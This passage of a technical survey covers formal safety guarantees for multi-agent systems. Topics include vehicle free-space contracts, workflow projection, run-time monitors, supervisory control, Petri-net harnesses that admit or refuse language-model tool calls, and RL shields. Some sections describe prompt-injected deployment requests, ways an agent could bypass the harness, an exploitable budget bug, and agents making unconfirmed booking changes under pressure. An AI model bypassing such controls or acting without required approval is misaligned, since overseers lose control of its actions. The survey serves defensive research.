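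The proof does not depend on how a vehicle chooses its speed. A trained driving policy could choose it, provided that something checks that δ + B(v′) ≤ f in every cycle and brakes if it does not hold. A designer can use a contract of this kind to build a shield, which is a run-time filter for a trained policy. But the proof assumes that the vehicle stays on its declared route, reports its position correctly and brakes at least as well as B predicts. If ice doubles the stopping distance and B does not account for this, the vehicle may leave its free space even though its controller followed the contract.

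The runtime can also apply traffic rules through the free space it grants, so vehicles do not need to be programmed with those rules. At a four-way stop, for example, a vehicle's free space ends at the stop sign until its turn comes.

### Keeping the traffic moving

The safety contracts would also hold if no vehicle ever moved. Bozga and Sifakis therefore add a second pair of contracts. The first requires a vehicle to move if its free space is at least f_min. The second requires the runtime to grant at least one vehicle f_min or more of free space if all vehicles have stopped. Together, these contracts ensure that traffic never stops permanently, but they do not prevent starvation, because one vehicle could wait forever while others move.

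Traffic rules alone do not satisfy the runtime's part of this contract. Vehicles can fill a roundabout so that none can reach an exit, while others wait to enter. This is a circular wait, and the runtime can prevent it by limiting the number of vehicles on each loop of road. If the loop has J junctions, and the stretches of road between them have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the limit is

w = J + ⌊ℓ₁ / f_min⌋ + ⌊ℓ₂ / f_min⌋ + … − 1,

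where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. One vehicle can block a junction, and a stretch of road is full when it has no gap of length f_min left. Take a roundabout with four junctions and four 20-metre stretches between them, with f_min = 5 m. It takes 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 vehicles to block it, so the runtime should admit at most 19. One gap is enough, because some vehicle can move into it and leave a gap behind.

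The evidence for the whole scheme is mathematical. Bozga and Sifakis were still developing their simulator and showed only two small examples, with 5 and 18 vehicles.

### Vehicles without a coordinator

Real roads have no runtime. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, drop it and have each vehicle work out its own free space from the traffic rules and what it can see. A vehicle that approaches a yield sign at first treats the sign as the end of its space. It extends the space across the junction only if

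V × t + B(V) ≤ d,

where t is the time it needs to clear the junction, d is the distance of the nearest vehicle arriving on the main road, and V is the speed limit there. The arriving vehicle could then drive at the limit for the whole time t and still stop before the junction. With a limit of 14 m/s, a crossing time of 4 seconds and the same brakes as before, d must be at least 56 + 28.8 = 84.8 m.

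If the vehicle sees nobody on the main road, it assumes that another vehicle is driving at the speed limit just beyond its view. This is safe but may cause long delays. In the example, a vehicle that can see only 60 m along the main road would never find the condition true and could wait at the sign forever. A runtime would have the information that the road was clear.

Bozga and Sifakis prove that the vehicles' free spaces never overlap if the vehicles start in a safe state, so collisions remain impossible. But the proof needs more assumptions than the one with a runtime:

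- Junctions and merging points have ordinary road between them.
- A vehicle's view never shrinks as it drives.
- Speed limits do not rise towards a junction.
- Each cycle is short enough, at most 200 milliseconds in one example.

Fog or a passing lorry could make the visibility assumption false. All vehicles must also obey the rules, since the yield-sign calculation fails if the arriving vehicle is speeding.

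The theorem covers safety but not progress. At a four-way stop, the vehicle that stopped first goes first, so two vehicles that stop at exactly the same time would block each other. The paper suggests ranking the entrances to break such ties. The method had not yet been implemented or simulated when the paper was written.

### Projecting a global protocol

Agents that coordinate through messages need guarantees about who sends what and when. If separate teams write the agents, one agent may wait for a message that no other agent sends. A designer can avoid this by writing a single protocol for the whole group and deriving each agent's part from it, a step called projection.

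Multiparty session types are a well-developed theory of projection. Yoshida and van Glabbeek (2026), in *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq*, give a recent version. The designer writes a global type, such as

A → B : {deploy. G₁, cancel. G₂}.

Here A sends B either "deploy" or "cancel", and the protocol continues as G₁ or G₂. Projection gives each participant a local type. A's local type allows it to send either message, and B's requires it to accept either one. A type checker then compares each participant's program with its local type.

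A third agent, C, does not receive A's message, so it cannot tell which branch A chose. The projection rule therefore requires C to behave identically in G₁ and G₂. If C should write release notes only after "deploy", the global type has no projection for C, and the designer has to add a message that tells C which branch was chosen.

Yoshida and van Glabbeek used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that programs that pass the type check never receive a message of the wrong kind and never deadlock. They also proved liveness, which means that a participant waiting to send or receive eventually does so. This result requires the global type to be balanced, meaning that any participant with something left to do must get its turn within a bounded number of steps. For example, a protocol is not balanced if A and B may exchange messages forever while C waits.

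### ZipperGen

These type checks work on a program's code, and a trained model has no code that shows what it will answer. Bollig and colleagues deal with this in ZipperGen, their tool for coordinating language-model agents, by keeping the model calls separate from the messages. A global workflow P has six possible forms:

```
P ::= ε                            do nothing
    | msg A(x) → B(y)              A sends x, and B stores it as y
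    | act A : y = f(x)             A runs f on x and stores the result as y
    | P₁ ; P₂                      P₁ followed by P₂
    | if c@B then P₁ else P₂       B chooses a branch
    | while c@B do P₁ exit P₂      B decides whether to repeat P₁
```

Actions are opaque, meaning that ZipperGen uses only the types of their input and output. An action f can be a call to a language model, a tool or a person. Each choice and each loop has an owner, written after the @ sign, and only the owner evaluates the condition c. The other agents involved have to find out what the owner decided.

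A loop based on coin tosses shows why this needs extra messages:

```
while heads@A do { act A: heads = toss() ; act B: b = step() } exit { ε }
```

A tosses a coin in each round and continues while it shows heads. B has to take one step per round. But only A sees the coin, and the workflow contains no message to B, so B cannot tell when to stop. Bollig and colleagues point out that any correct implementation must send B a signal in every round. ZipperGen adds these control messages during projection and produces two programs:

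```
program for A
    while heads do { send true to B ; heads = toss() }
    exit { send false to B }

program for B
    while the next message from A is true do { b = step() }
    exit { ε }
```

Suppose `heads` starts as true. A sends true, tosses heads, sends true again, tosses tails and sends false. B receives true, true and false, so it takes two steps and stops. The channel keeps messages in order, so B takes the right number of steps even if A finishes before B starts. This works the same way if `toss` is a language model that judges whether a bug still needs work. A loop with k rounds needs k + 1 control messages to each other agent involved.

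Control messages also solve the problem that C had under session types. ZipperGen informs every agent that takes part in either branch which one was chosen, so the agents can behave differently in each, and every well-typed workflow has a projection. In one example, a planner may send its plan to a human reviewer while another agent carries it out. An orchestrator collects the results. If it handled messages as they arrived, it could take the result of the plan before the review and get stuck. The planner's control message indicates whether the orchestrator should wait for a review first.

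### What the ZipperGen theorem covers

Bollig and colleagues proved that the projected programs do what the global workflow describes. Every run of the workflow corresponds to a run of the separate programs with control messages added. Conversely, deleting the control messages from any complete run of the programs gives a run of the workflow. Every partial run of the programs can be continued to complete the workflow, so the programs cannot deadlock.

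The hardest case is the sequence P₁ ; P₂, because one agent may start P₂ while another is still busy with P₁. The paper's "Zipper lemma" shows that the agents can always finish P₁ in a way that fits whatever has already happened in P₂. A designer can therefore join two workflows without checking the combined workflow for deadlocks.

The theorem guarantees that a run can always finish, but not that it will. It covers only finite runs and does not cover fairness. If A's coin always lands on heads, the loop never ends. A designer can add a counter that stops a loop after a set number of rounds, as in the example where two models discuss a diagnosis until they agree. Even then, the workflow hangs if a model call never returns.

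Opaque actions can also hide a conflict over outside resources. Consider this workflow:

```
act A: x = fix() ; act B: y = configure()
```

Suppose `fix` locks R and then D, while `configure` locks D and then R. The semicolon orders steps only within each agent, and here each agent has only one step, so B does not wait for A. Both actions may therefore run at the same time and deadlock. The theorem is still correct, because it concerns only messages and assumes that actions return.

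The designer can fix this by adding a message:

```
act A: x = fix() ; msg A(x) → B(x) ; act B: y = configure()
```

B's program now begins by waiting for A's message, which A sends only after `fix` has returned. This prevents the two actions from competing for R and D, but also from running in parallel. The same technique can make an agent wait for a person's approval before it deploys. In both cases, the designer has to know which actions conflict, because ZipperGen cannot inspect what happens inside an action.

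### Workflows written at run time

A designer may not know in advance how to divide up a task, so ZipperGen lets a language model write the workflow while the system is running. If the model wrote a separate program for each agent, it would have to match every send with a receive in every branch. Instead, it writes one global workflow, and ZipperGen checks the syntax, the types and where each value comes from before projecting and running it. The proof applies to this workflow just as it does to one written by a person.

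Bollig and colleagues tested this with a small arithmetic task. Each model had to spread the calculation of

(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x)

over three calculator agents. For x = 3, the formula divides by zero, and the instructions said that the whole answer should then be 0. Each model had five runs with x = 2 and five with x = 3. If the checks rejected a workflow, the model received the error message and could try again, up to eight attempts in total.

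| Model | Runs | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six gave the wrong answer. In each of the six, the model had replaced only the division with 0, which gives −10. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow every time but made this mistake in four of its five runs with x = 3. The models are old, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current ones. But whichever model writes the workflow, the checks can still accept one that coordinates perfectly and computes the wrong thing.

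A generated workflow cannot read the variables of the workflow that called it, but its actions can still change files or deploy software. By default, the planning model may use only the actions the operator supplies, and it may not add choices or loops. The operator can therefore prevent the conflict over R and D by supplying only the "submit change" tool from the earlier example, which always takes R before D, instead of separate actions that take one lock each. The model can then arrange its agents in any way without reintroducing the deadlock.

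## Supervisors that admit or refuse each action

Run-time enforcement lets agents keep broad tools, but it cannot enforce every rule. The rules it can enforce depend on which actions the supervisor can stop and how far ahead it can look.

### What a monitor can enforce

The simplest checking component is a monitor, which watches a run and stops it just before a step that would break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has nothing to go on except the run so far, and this restricts the rules it can enforce:

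- **The rule must apply to each run separately.** "A's messages reveal nothing about the password" fails this test, because it depends on what A would have sent if the password had been different.
- **The monitor cannot count on a later repair.** The run may end at any moment, so the monitor must stop it as soon as it breaks the rule, even if a later step could have put things right.
- **Every violation must show up after finitely many steps.** Otherwise the monitor never has grounds to stop the run.

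Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. A monitor can enforce mutual exclusion on the repository R by stopping agent B from taking R while agent A holds it. It cannot enforce "no agent waits forever for the deployment slot D", because that is a liveness property.

Some safety properties are also impossible for a monitor to enforce. "B gets D within ten minutes" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot prevent ten minutes from passing. If the limit were ten steps of the run, a monitor could enforce it by halting everything before the tenth step, but B still would not get D.

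*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks and failures. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login, but it cannot enforce "every request leads to a delivery within three time units" because a clock tick breaks that rule and the monitor cannot prevent it. If a finite automaton can describe a rule, a computer can decide whether a monitor could enforce it, although the calculation may be very slow.

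A monitor might do better if it could change a run instead of only stopping it. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can suppress an agent's actions and insert actions of their own. They required these monitors to be sound (the resulting run always obeys the rule) and transparent (a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning).

Even with the extra powers, a monitor can enforce only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must let each acceptable action through before checking the next. But a monitor that may hold actions back can enforce any property of runs that end. In one example, customers must pay for the apples they take, so the monitor holds back the taking of apples until the customer pays, and then releases both actions together.

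Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that rules are harder to enforce on runs that never end. One example is the rule that agents eventually release every resource they acquire. If R is the only resource, the monitor can hold back A's actions from the moment A takes R until A releases it. With both R and D, the periods when agents hold resources may overlap forever: A takes R, B takes D, A releases R and takes it again, B releases D and takes it again, and so on. This run obeys the rule because each agent always releases what it takes. But after the first step at least one resource is always held, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely let through the actions it is holding back.

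Holding actions back also works poorly for language models. A model that asks to read a file needs the contents before it can choose its next action, and Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Refusing the action and telling the agent is more practical, since the agent can then try something else. According to Schneider, a monitor that can either refuse actions this way or halt the run enforces the same properties as one that can only halt it.

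### Refusing early enough

A monitor that checks only the next step may act too late. Suppose agents ask for D by joining a queue, and the deployment platform automatically gives D to the first agent in the queue. If A holds R when the platform gives D to B, the two agents are deadlocked. A monitor cannot refuse the handover, so it can prevent the deadlock only by refusing an earlier action, such as B's request to join the queue.

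A supervisor is a component that uses a model of the whole system to decide whether to admit or refuse each action. Ramadge and Wonham published the theory of supervisors, called supervisory control, in 1987. It divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can refuse, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. An agent's tool calls are controllable, while tool results, human decisions and outside incidents are not.

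*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) states the theory's central condition. Let K be the set of runs that the designer wants to allow. A supervisor can restrict the system to exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. Pham and Seow (2014), in *Multiagent Conflict Resolution for a Specification Network of Discrete-Event Coordinating Agents*, define controllability as follows. Let K̄ contain the runs in K and all their beginnings. Then K is controllable if, for every s in K̄ and every uncontrollable event u,

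su is possible ⇒ su ∈ K̄.

Controllability means that no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed run into a forbidden one. Observability means that the supervisor never has to decide differently in two situations that look the same to it.

If K is not controllable, a computer can find the largest part of it that is. For a system with finitely many states, the calculation works backwards from the forbidden ones:

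1. Remove all forbidden states.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat until there are none left.
3. Remove every state from which the agents can no longer finish without passing through a removed state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

The supervisor then allows a controllable action only if it leads to a remaining state. Step 3 makes the supervisor nonblocking, which means the agents always have a way to finish, though they may not take it. Without this step, a supervisor could be safe by refusing everything. If the calculation removes the starting state, no supervisor can be both safe and nonblocking.

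The computed supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning that it refuses only the actions that every safe, nonblocking supervisor would have to refuse. The set of states that the system can reach under any other such supervisor contains no forbidden states, no uncontrollable event leads out of the set, and each state has a path to a finished state within the set. The calculation therefore never removes any of these states, so the computed supervisor allows every action that the other one allows.

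In the example with A and B, mutual exclusion leaves nine joint states, two of which are deadlocks. Step 3 removes those two because neither agent can finish from them. In the remaining seven states, at most one agent holds anything, so the supervisor refuses an agent's request while the other agent holds R or D. The rule "take R before D" leaves only five reachable states, because no agent can hold D alone. The supervisor prevents the same deadlock but lets each agent take the resources in either order.

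The version with a queue shows why the calculation has to repeat its steps. Step 3 removes the state in which A holds R and B holds D. Step 2 then removes the state in which A holds R and B is next in the queue for D, because the platform's handover leads from that state to the deadlock. The supervisor therefore refuses to let B join the queue while A holds R, and refuses to let A take R while B is in the queue.

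The calculation covers every action that A or B could propose, however they choose.

### A lock with one monitor place

Listing every state soon becomes impractical, but a supervisor can enforce rules about counting without doing so. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses this shortcut to control language-model agents. It describes the system as a Petri net, which consists of places that hold marks and transitions that move them. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough marks. When it fires, it removes those marks and adds marks to its output places.

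A lock on R needs one extra place, called a monitor place, which starts with one mark. An agent takes the mark when it enters R and returns it when it exits:

| Event | Marks in the monitor place afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| A enters | 0 |
| B asks to enter and the net refuses | 0 |
| A exits | 1 |
| B enters | 0 |

The number of marks in the monitor place is always

1 − entries + exits.

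A place cannot hold a negative number of marks, so entries can never exceed exits by more than one. The net must also prevent B from "exiting" when it is not inside, which would create a second mark. Each agent therefore has its own place, which holds a mark while that agent is inside. Entering moves the mark from the monitor place to the agent's place, and exiting moves it back. These places together always hold exactly one mark, so at most one agent can be inside.

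The same method works for any rule of the form

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … ≤ b,

where nᵢ is the number of times transition i has fired, and the cᵢ and b are whole numbers, with b at least 0. The monitor place starts with b marks. A transition with a positive cᵢ takes cᵢ marks each time it fires, and one with a negative cᵢ adds that many. For a pool of 12 GPU slots, the place starts with 12 marks. The guarantee follows from the arrows in the net, so nobody has to list the states.

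If the supervisor can refuse every transition that takes marks, the monitor place is also maximally permissive for its own rule. But it does not prevent deadlock. With one monitor place for R and another for D, A can take R's mark while B takes D's, and each then waits for the other. A third monitor place, also with one mark, prevents this. An agent takes that mark along with its first resource and returns it after releasing both, which leaves exactly the seven states that the backward calculation kept.

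### An execution harness for language models

A language model's harness is the software that carries out its tool calls. Gu and Zhu add a component that admits a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

1. The text of the proposal corresponds to an action in the net that belongs to this agent.
2. A validator accepts the arguments, for example by comparing them with a list of permitted recipients.
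3. The places hold the marks that the action needs.
4. The supervisor allows the action in the current state.

If any check fails, the model receives an error and can propose something else.

Approvals and budgets are marks that an action uses up. When a human approves a deployment, a mark appears, and the deployment takes it, so the number of deployments cannot exceed the number of approvals. If the software recorded the approval as a flag that says "approved", an agent could deploy repeatedly after one approval. For conditions that should remain true after use, such as "releases are not frozen", the transition takes the mark and immediately puts it back. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the approved software, so that an agent cannot use the approval to deploy something else.

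These checks help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. If a bug report contains a hidden order to deploy immediately, the model may propose a deployment, but the net refuses it because there is no approval mark. The net does not check content, so it would admit a patch with a backdoor if the patch passed its tests and a human approved it.

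Gu and Zhu analyzed an agent that plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains human approval and deploys. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and the forbidden states are those in which a release went live during a freeze. In one version of the net, a rollout that has started completes by itself. The supervisor can refuse neither an incident during the rollout nor the completion that follows. The backward calculation therefore removes every state with a rollout in progress, so no safe supervisor lets the agent deploy. If test results and human approvals are also uncontrollable, as they are in practice, no supervisor can be both safe and nonblocking, because the agent may receive an approval it can never use.

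The calculation had exposed a flaw in the deployment process that no run-time check could have fixed. The solution was to split the rollout into two steps. The platform first prepares the release, and the agent then needs permission to publish it. If a freeze begins in between, the supervisor refuses publication until the freeze ends. The calculation removes only the two forbidden states from the 32 that this net can reach.

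Gu and Zhu also tested the harness with a script that imitated an agent. Injected instructions made the script ask to deploy immediately in up to half of its proposals. Even without injections, it sometimes proposed a legitimate action too early. A classifier that blocked only suspicious proposals let unauthorised deployments through in about 15% of the episodes without injections, because an early request from an honest agent does not look suspicious. The harness let none through, which was certain in advance because the net cannot admit a deployment without an approval mark. The script completed every task under the harness, but it was written to continue with the next step after a refusal, so the test does not show how a real model would react.

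### Four assumptions about the running system

The supervisor's guarantee is about the net, which leaves out most of the real system. Gu and Zhu proved that the real system also stays safe if four assumptions hold. For each of them, they give an example of how the guarantee fails without it:

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The net and the system match at the start. | The net starts with an approval that no human gave. |
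| Each step keeps them matched. | The interface treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes the test copy. |
| Every state that the net permits is safe in reality. | The designer forgot to include leaked passwords among the forbidden states. |
| No action or outside event bypasses the harness. | The agent contacts the deployment service directly from a command line, or an incident freezes releases and nobody reports it to the harness. |

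The proof is by induction. The net and the system match at the start. Every later step is an admitted action, a reported event or an internal step such as reasoning, and all three keep the net and the system matched. A safe supervisor never lets the net reach a forbidden state, so the real system stays safe too.

The last assumption is complete mediation, extended to cover outside events as well as the agent's actions. An operator can enforce it for actions by running the agent in a sandbox and giving the passwords only to the harness, but a sandbox cannot ensure that outside events are reported to the harness. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness check whether a freeze is in force before it admits a release. A freeze could still begin between the check and the release, so they also require that no outside event occur between the admission of an action and its effect.

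When agents share resources, the second assumption means that the harness must handle proposals one at a time, just as a lock service must check and grant a lock in a single step. The harness must also record an event only after it has happened. A lease that expires while A is stalled breaks this requirement, so R still needs fencing tokens to reject A's late writes.

### Refusals cost model calls

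In classical supervisory control, a refused event does not happen, but a language model usually tries again after a refusal, and each attempt requires another model call. Gu and Zhu show that the maximally permissive supervisor can therefore hinder an agent far more than a stricter one.

In their example, an agent can go straight to its goal or enter a "room" first. It proposes the room with probability a and the direct route otherwise. Inside the room, it proposes an unsafe action with probability b and otherwise leaves for the goal. For instance, the room could be a web page with a hidden instruction that the agent keeps trying to follow. Being in the room is safe, so the maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and then refuses the unsafe action each time. A stricter supervisor refuses entry. The expected numbers of refusals are

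permissive: ab / (1 − b)    strict: a / (1 − a).

If a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the permissive supervisor refuses 49.5 proposals on average, and the strict supervisor refuses 1. The ratio of these averages grows without limit as b approaches 1. If the agent may make only 20 calls, it runs out of calls in about 41% of runs under the permissive supervisor and in about one run in a million under the strict supervisor.

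Gu and Zhu therefore calculate which additional actions the supervisor should refuse to minimize the expected cost. The calculation needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action in each state. A wrong estimate cannot make the system unsafe, because the new supervisor allows only actions that the permissive one also allows, but a wrong estimate can raise that cost. For example, if the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 but the estimate is a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the calculation yields the strict supervisor, under which the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of 2.

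In a second example, the release agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order. While both remain, it proposes each with probability 0.425 and something unusable with probability 0.15. If it runs the scan first, it then proposes the tests with probability 0.85. If it runs the tests first, it then asks to deploy too early with probability h and proposes the scan with probability 1 − h.

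Suppose the agent proposes the tests first. If the supervisor agrees, the agent needs an average of 1/(1 − h) further calls to propose the scan. If the supervisor refuses, it needs 1/0.425 calls to propose the scan and then 1/0.85 to propose the tests. Refusing is therefore cheaper if

1/(1 − h) > 1/0.425 + 1/0.85 = 60/17,

which means h > 43/60, or about 72%. Above this threshold, the supervisor should insist that the scan come first. One monitor place is enough to do this. It starts empty, the scan adds a mark, and the tests take it. At h = 0.9, premature requests add an average of 4.4 refusals to a run under the permissive supervisor, while insisting on the scan first adds only 1.2.

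The figure of 43/60 depends on these illustrative probabilities, which do not come from a real agent. The calculation also assumes that a refused agent chooses again with the same probabilities. A real model may adjust its next call after the error, repeat the same call or stop.

Refusals are especially wasteful when the only problem is that another agent holds a lock. If A holds R for four minutes and each of B's attempts takes ten seconds, B could make 24 useless calls. The harness could avoid these by keeping B's first request waiting and admitting it when the mark returns, after checking that the request still makes sense.

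### The cost of computing a supervisor

The supervisor's calculations take place before the agents start. At run time, the harness only has to look up which actions the supervisor allows in the current state. For a net with N reachable states and T transitions, finding the maximally permissive supervisor takes time proportional to at most

N² × T.

The limit is about 18,000 steps for the release agent, which has 32 states and 18 transitions. In the earlier example of ten agents with about a million joint states, it would be about 4 × 10¹³ steps if each agent had four actions. The actual number may be much lower, since the limit assumes that each pass removes very few states.

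Monitor places avoid the problem for counting rules but do not ensure that the agents can finish. Pham and Seow instead compute a separate module for each rule, covering only the agents it affects, and then add modules that resolve conflicts between the rules. This avoids building a single model of all the agents and rules.

### Offering only the legal tools

A harness can avoid many refusals by offering the model only actions that the harness would allow. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that does this. The developer specifies when each tool is legal, and on each turn the library offers the model only the legal tools. If the model calls any other tool, the library returns an error before the call has any effect. The library also rejects any protocol with a state from which no final state is reachable, which is similar to requiring a nonblocking supervisor.

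Sikaroudi tested Concordat on 50 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. A standard agent had this rule in its instructions and always had access to all the tools. The Concordat agent received the tools for changing bookings only when the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Another language model played the customer. When first asked to confirm a change, it had to push back with a reply such as "just do it and stop asking".

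| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The differences in tasks passed were small enough to be due to chance. Neither Haiku agent broke the rule with cooperative customers, so tests without pressure would have missed the problem. The benchmark's scoring also missed much of it. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks but still received full marks in 8, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

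The Concordat agent's zeros are less informative than they look because, as Sikaroudi points out, the library and the measurement use the same definition of "yes", so the agent could not have failed. That definition is also crude, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". The useful evidence is that the standard agent often broke the rule and that enforcing the rule did not clearly reduce success.

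Withholding tools largely avoided refusals. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the Concordat agent tried only once to make a change without a "yes". But restricting its tools sometimes led it to give up. The standard Haiku agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed, and in 11 of these the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after repeated pushback. Sikaroudi then told the agent to keep asking for a "yes" instead. GPT-4.1, which ran only with the new instructions, transferred fewer customers with Concordat than without it (7 compared with 11). Since the model changed along with the instructions, this does not show how much the instructions helped.

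Offering an agent only legal tools also reveals which actions the supervisor allows. Gu and Zhu's cost calculation assumes that the agent does not know this, and they warn that an attacker who controls the agent could use the knowledge. For an honest agent, avoiding wasted calls may be worth the risk.

Concordat also has a rule for shared budgets. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first's, so they cannot spend the same money twice. The rule is correct, but a bug in an early version's enforcement code let agents get around it. The code accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing work over.

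The airline tests cover the order in which a single agent acts, with no other agent competing for the same booking. With competition, the list of legal tools could become outdated before an agent acts on it. Suppose the harness offers A the tool for taking D because D is free, but B takes D while A's model is still producing its answer. The harness would have to check A's call again when it arrives and refuse it. Agents that share resources would therefore still face refusals even if the harness offered them only legal tools.

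## Shields for agents trained by reinforcement learning

A harness can refuse a language model's tool call and wait for another, but a moving robot may crash while it waits. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, researchers use a shield, a kind of supervisor that removes unsafe actions at run time or replaces them with safe ones. A shield can also protect agents during training, when they learn by trial and error.

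Penalizing collisions during training does not give the same protection as a shield. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of agents to cross small grid maps, with increasingly large penalties for collisions. For agents that learned independently, higher penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions, and on two of the four maps the agents learned to give up on reaching their goals.

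### From a rule to a table of allowed actions

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues explain how to build a shield with an example in which a blue and an orange agent share a row of six cells. Each can move left, move right or stay. Suppose blue is to the left of orange, and let g be the distance between them. The construction has six steps:

1. Write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole runs. The symbol □ means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". For blue on the left, the rule is □¬(g = 0 ∨ (g = 1 and the moves are (stay, left), (right, left) or (right, stay))), with blue's move first.
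2. Translate the rule into a finite automaton that follows the run and enters a bad state as soon as the run breaks the rule.
3. Describe the environment with a second automaton. This can be coarse. Here it tracks only the distance and how each pair of moves changes it.
4. Combine the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment presents an observation and the agents respond with a joint action. The agents lose if the game reaches a bad state.
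5. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the agents can avoid losing forever. As with a supervisor, a computer does this by working backwards from the bad states.
6. For each remaining state, list the joint actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The two agents have 3 × 3 = 9 joint actions. At distance 1, the table allows six of them. At distance 2, it allows eight, because only (right, left) would put both agents in the same cell. At larger distances, it allows all nine.

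If agents cannot stop immediately, the winning region also excludes safe states from which they can no longer avoid an unsafe one, such as when a car is still on the road but too close to a cliff to brake in time.

### Shields in training and in use

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) explains that a shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle a changing list. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely but replaces unsafe choices. It works with any learning algorithm but may distort learning, because the outcome may come from an action the policy did not choose.

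The post-shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues changes the actions of as few agents as possible and penalises only those agents. If the blue agent stays where it is and the orange agent tries to move into the blue agent's cell, the shield makes the orange agent stay too and deducts a point from its reward.

As with a supervisor, the policy can remain a black box, because every action the shield allows keeps the run in the winning region. Even an untrained policy is therefore safe when shielded, and developers can retrain or replace the policy without computing a new shield.

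Shields can make learning easier as well as safer. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an adversary. The agent quickly learned the task with a shield that allowed no risk, whereas the adversary kept catching the unshielded agent throughout training.

In an environment with chance events, there may be no perfectly safe action. Pranger and Könighofer's software then calculates a risk for each action a in each state s:

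risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′).

The sum covers every possible next state s′, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from s′. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one.

With a threshold of 1%, the risk over a whole run can exceed 1%, because the formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

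### What local shields lose

When several agents act at once, whether one agent's action is safe may depend on what the others do. A central shield checks the joint action, so it needs instant communication with every agent. A local shield filters one agent's actions without access to the others' current choices.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the difference with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint choice (1,1) is unsafe, and the team receives the highest reward from (1,0).

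| Shielding | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 or 1, but not both agents 1 | 0 or 1, but not both agents 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Cautious local | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Local, agent 2 promises to choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |

A cautious local shield allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Neither agent can then choose 1, so the team loses its best joint action. If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1, which makes (1,0) available again.

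No pair of local shields can allow all three safe joint actions. If agent 1 may choose from a set R₁ and agent 2 from a set R₂, the possible joint actions are all the pairs in R₁ × R₂. If these include both (1,0) and (0,1), they also include the unsafe action (1,1). The promise therefore restores (1,0) but rules out (0,1). If 1 means "enter the junction", agent 2 never enters, so a contract that is best for the team can starve one of its members.

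### From central shields to local ones

The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues eliminated collisions on all four maps. On three of them, the agents also reached their goals in fewer steps than without a shield. But computing the shield failed for more than two agents, because the numbers of joint states and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Their second method, factored shielding, divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. In two tests with four agents, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one and 14,419 times in the other over 20,000 training episodes, while the shielded agents never collided. The border checks slowed the agents down, and on all four original maps they needed slightly more steps than with a central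 shield. The designers also had to choose the blocks by hand, and the agents still had to communicate with the shields.

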